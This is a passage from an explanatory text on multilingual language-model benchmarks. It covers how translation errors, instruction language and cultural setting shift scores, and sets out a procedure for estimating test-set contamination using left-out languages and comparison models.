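The language of the instructions used in tuning also affects how far scores drop in unseen languages. Muennighoff and colleagues trained another version of BLOOMZ partly on machine-translated instructions in the languages of xP3. When tested with translated instructions, this version scored 41.2% on XNLI in the tuned languages and 35.7% in the left-out ones. This 5.5-point drop is five times the standard model's, probably because this version had learned to follow instructions in the tuned languages but not in the others. Such a model needs to be compared with one tuned the same way, or the evaluator may mistake familiarity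 with Spanish instructions for inflation.

### Translations that change the score

In a parallel benchmark, the German questions are supposed to be as hard as the Spanish ones for someone who speaks both languages. Bad translations break this assumption. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that translation errors in machine-translated benchmarks were associated with lower accuracy, even after controlling for whether the model had answered the English question correctly and whether the English original was itself flawed.

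These errors also occur in languages with plenty of data. In *Test Set Quality in Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Kranti, Bernier-Colborne and colleagues (2025) checked recent French and Telugu test sets by hand, corrected the errors they found and tested several models again. In both languages, some scores differed by almost 10% between the original and corrected versions. A faulty French test can therefore change a gap as much as a substantial leak would, even though most models know French well.

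Careful translation doesn't remove the problem. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 25 models answered the same questions in English, in the benchmark's human translation and in a new translation by a language model. On XNLI they averaged 91.2% in English, 81.2% on the human translations and 87.1% on the new ones. On Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test, the figures were 98.8%, 94.1% and 97.7%. The models did better on the new translation in all 23 combinations of test and language, although only 12 of the differences were statistically significant.

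Changing the translator therefore cut the XNLI gap from 10 points to about 4. The paper's explanation is that language models translate closely, producing sentences that resemble the English and are easier for these models. Contamination could also produce this rise in scores, because a model that had memorised the English questions might recognise a close translation more easily than a free one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every version came from the same published questions.

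Choenni and colleagues are more optimistic about machine translation. They translated XNLI, PAWS-X, XCOPA and XStoryCloze into up to 198 languages and compared accuracy on these versions with accuracy on the existing human translations. The average difference was 2.6%, which they consider small enough to make machine translation an acceptable substitute. Using it is reasonable for estimating how a model does across many languages, and it lets evaluators test BLOOMZ in 131 unseen languages.

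An average difference of 2.6 points isn't small when the leak being measured is worth four or five, and the difference was larger in some languages. When the translation changed, XLM-R's XCOPA score went from 49% to 59% in Quechua and from 66% to 58% in Swahili. On XStoryCloze, Aya lost an average of 4.7 points on the machine-translated version, and BLOOMZ lost only 1.1. A model that had memorised the official wording would lose points this way, but so would a strong model if the stories were badly translated, while a weaker model would lose less because it couldn't answer those stories anyway.

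Translation can also make a question easier. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) points out that XCOPA's items in other languages are all translated from English, and that models may pick up English cues preserved in the translation. In one of the paper's tests, a language model rewrites items to sound more natural while keeping their content. If a model scores lower on the rewritten items, the translated wording may have been helping it, although the rewriting could also have introduced mistakes.

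### Questions from another culture

A translated question keeps the cultural setting of its source. XQuAD's question about an American football player's sacks is still about American football when translated into Vietnamese. This doesn't necessarily distort a comparison between two translations, because both require the same knowledge. The setting matters more when an evaluator uses the score to judge how well a model works for speakers of the target language.

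Choenni and colleagues cite a case in which models understood "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" but not the Indonesian saying "Bamboo shoots are not far from the clump". *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), a study of Icelandic tests, warns that translated tests without cultural adaptation can overestimate a model's abilities for this reason. The overestimate would occur even if no test data had leaked into training.

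*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares translated MMLU with native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages, using 29 models and allowing for strong models' tendency to do well on most tests. Translated questions were a good substitute for native ones on widely taught school subjects but a less reliable one for local knowledge.

Translated tests can also miss differences between models. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (2024) compares models tuned on native instructions with models tuned on translated ones. The two groups differed notably on native tests and on tests that required written answers, especially among the better models, but not on other kinds of test. So two models with the same score on a translated multiple-choice test may not be equally good at the language, which makes it harder to find a well-matched comparison model.

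### When a good score hides a leak

A small gap is just as hard to interpret as a large one. mT0 did slightly better on XNLI in the left-out languages than in the others. Its tuning data included no known XNLI items, so the scores were probably similar because it had learned both groups of languages in pretraining. But a model that had memorised the answers and could use them in every language would also score about the same in both groups.

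The carry-over experiments suggest that a model may recognise a question in a language in which it couldn't otherwise answer it. A surprisingly good score in an unseen language is a reason to check for this, but isn't evidence of it on its own. BLOOMZ's 74% in Italian on XCOPA and XLM-R's results on PAWS-X both came without a known leak of the test questions.

Comparison models don't settle the question either. The estimated inflation can be negative if leaked answers help the suspect model more in German than in Spanish, but a negative estimate isn't a reliable warning sign, because differences in language ability can also produce one. Treating mT0 as the suspect and BLOOMZ as the clean comparison gives an estimate of minus 17 points on XStoryCloze, just because mT0 is better at the left-out languages.

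An evaluator can check for carry-over more directly by writing new questions in the style of the benchmark, translating them into German along with the published ones, and comparing the model's scores on the two sets. If the sets are equally difficult, a higher score on the published questions is evidence of carry-over.

### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to use left-out languages to check for inflation could proceed as follows.

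1. Choose several left-out languages in which the model clearly beats both random guessing and the score for always giving the commonest answer. Averaging over them makes the result less dependent on one unusual language like Burmese.
2. Use the same English instructions throughout, in several wordings, and take the median score.
3. Ask speakers to check a sample of the questions in each language. Then score a second translation to see how much the result changes.
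4. Subtract the drop of at least one comparison model, preferably a version of the same base model that wasn't tuned on the benchmark.
5. Repeat the calculation with the same models and languages on tests that none of the models trained on. The estimates should be close to zero, so their actual size indicates how large an error to expect.
6. Compare published questions with new ones in a left-out language to look for carry-over.

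The fifth step requires clean tests, which are hard to find for recent models. Contamination detectors are least reliable in languages with little text, so a negative result there wouldn't establish that a test was clean. Without a clean test, the evaluator has no good way to tell an estimate of 8 points from the method's ordinary error.

An evaluator with enough new questions for the last step could give them to the model in Spanish and measure the inflation there directly, which would make testing in German unnecessary. The language comparison is therefore most useful when writing a full set of new questions would cost too much. A small set can still reveal a large carry-over effect, but with 200 questions and a score near 70%, sampling error alone is about 3 points.

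Outsiders can't train a matched version of the model, so they often have to use a comparison model that differs in many ways. When mT0 was the comparison for BLOOMZ, the false estimates on held-out tests reached 17 points, so an estimate of 10 points on PAWS-X would be weak evidence that its test questions had leaked.
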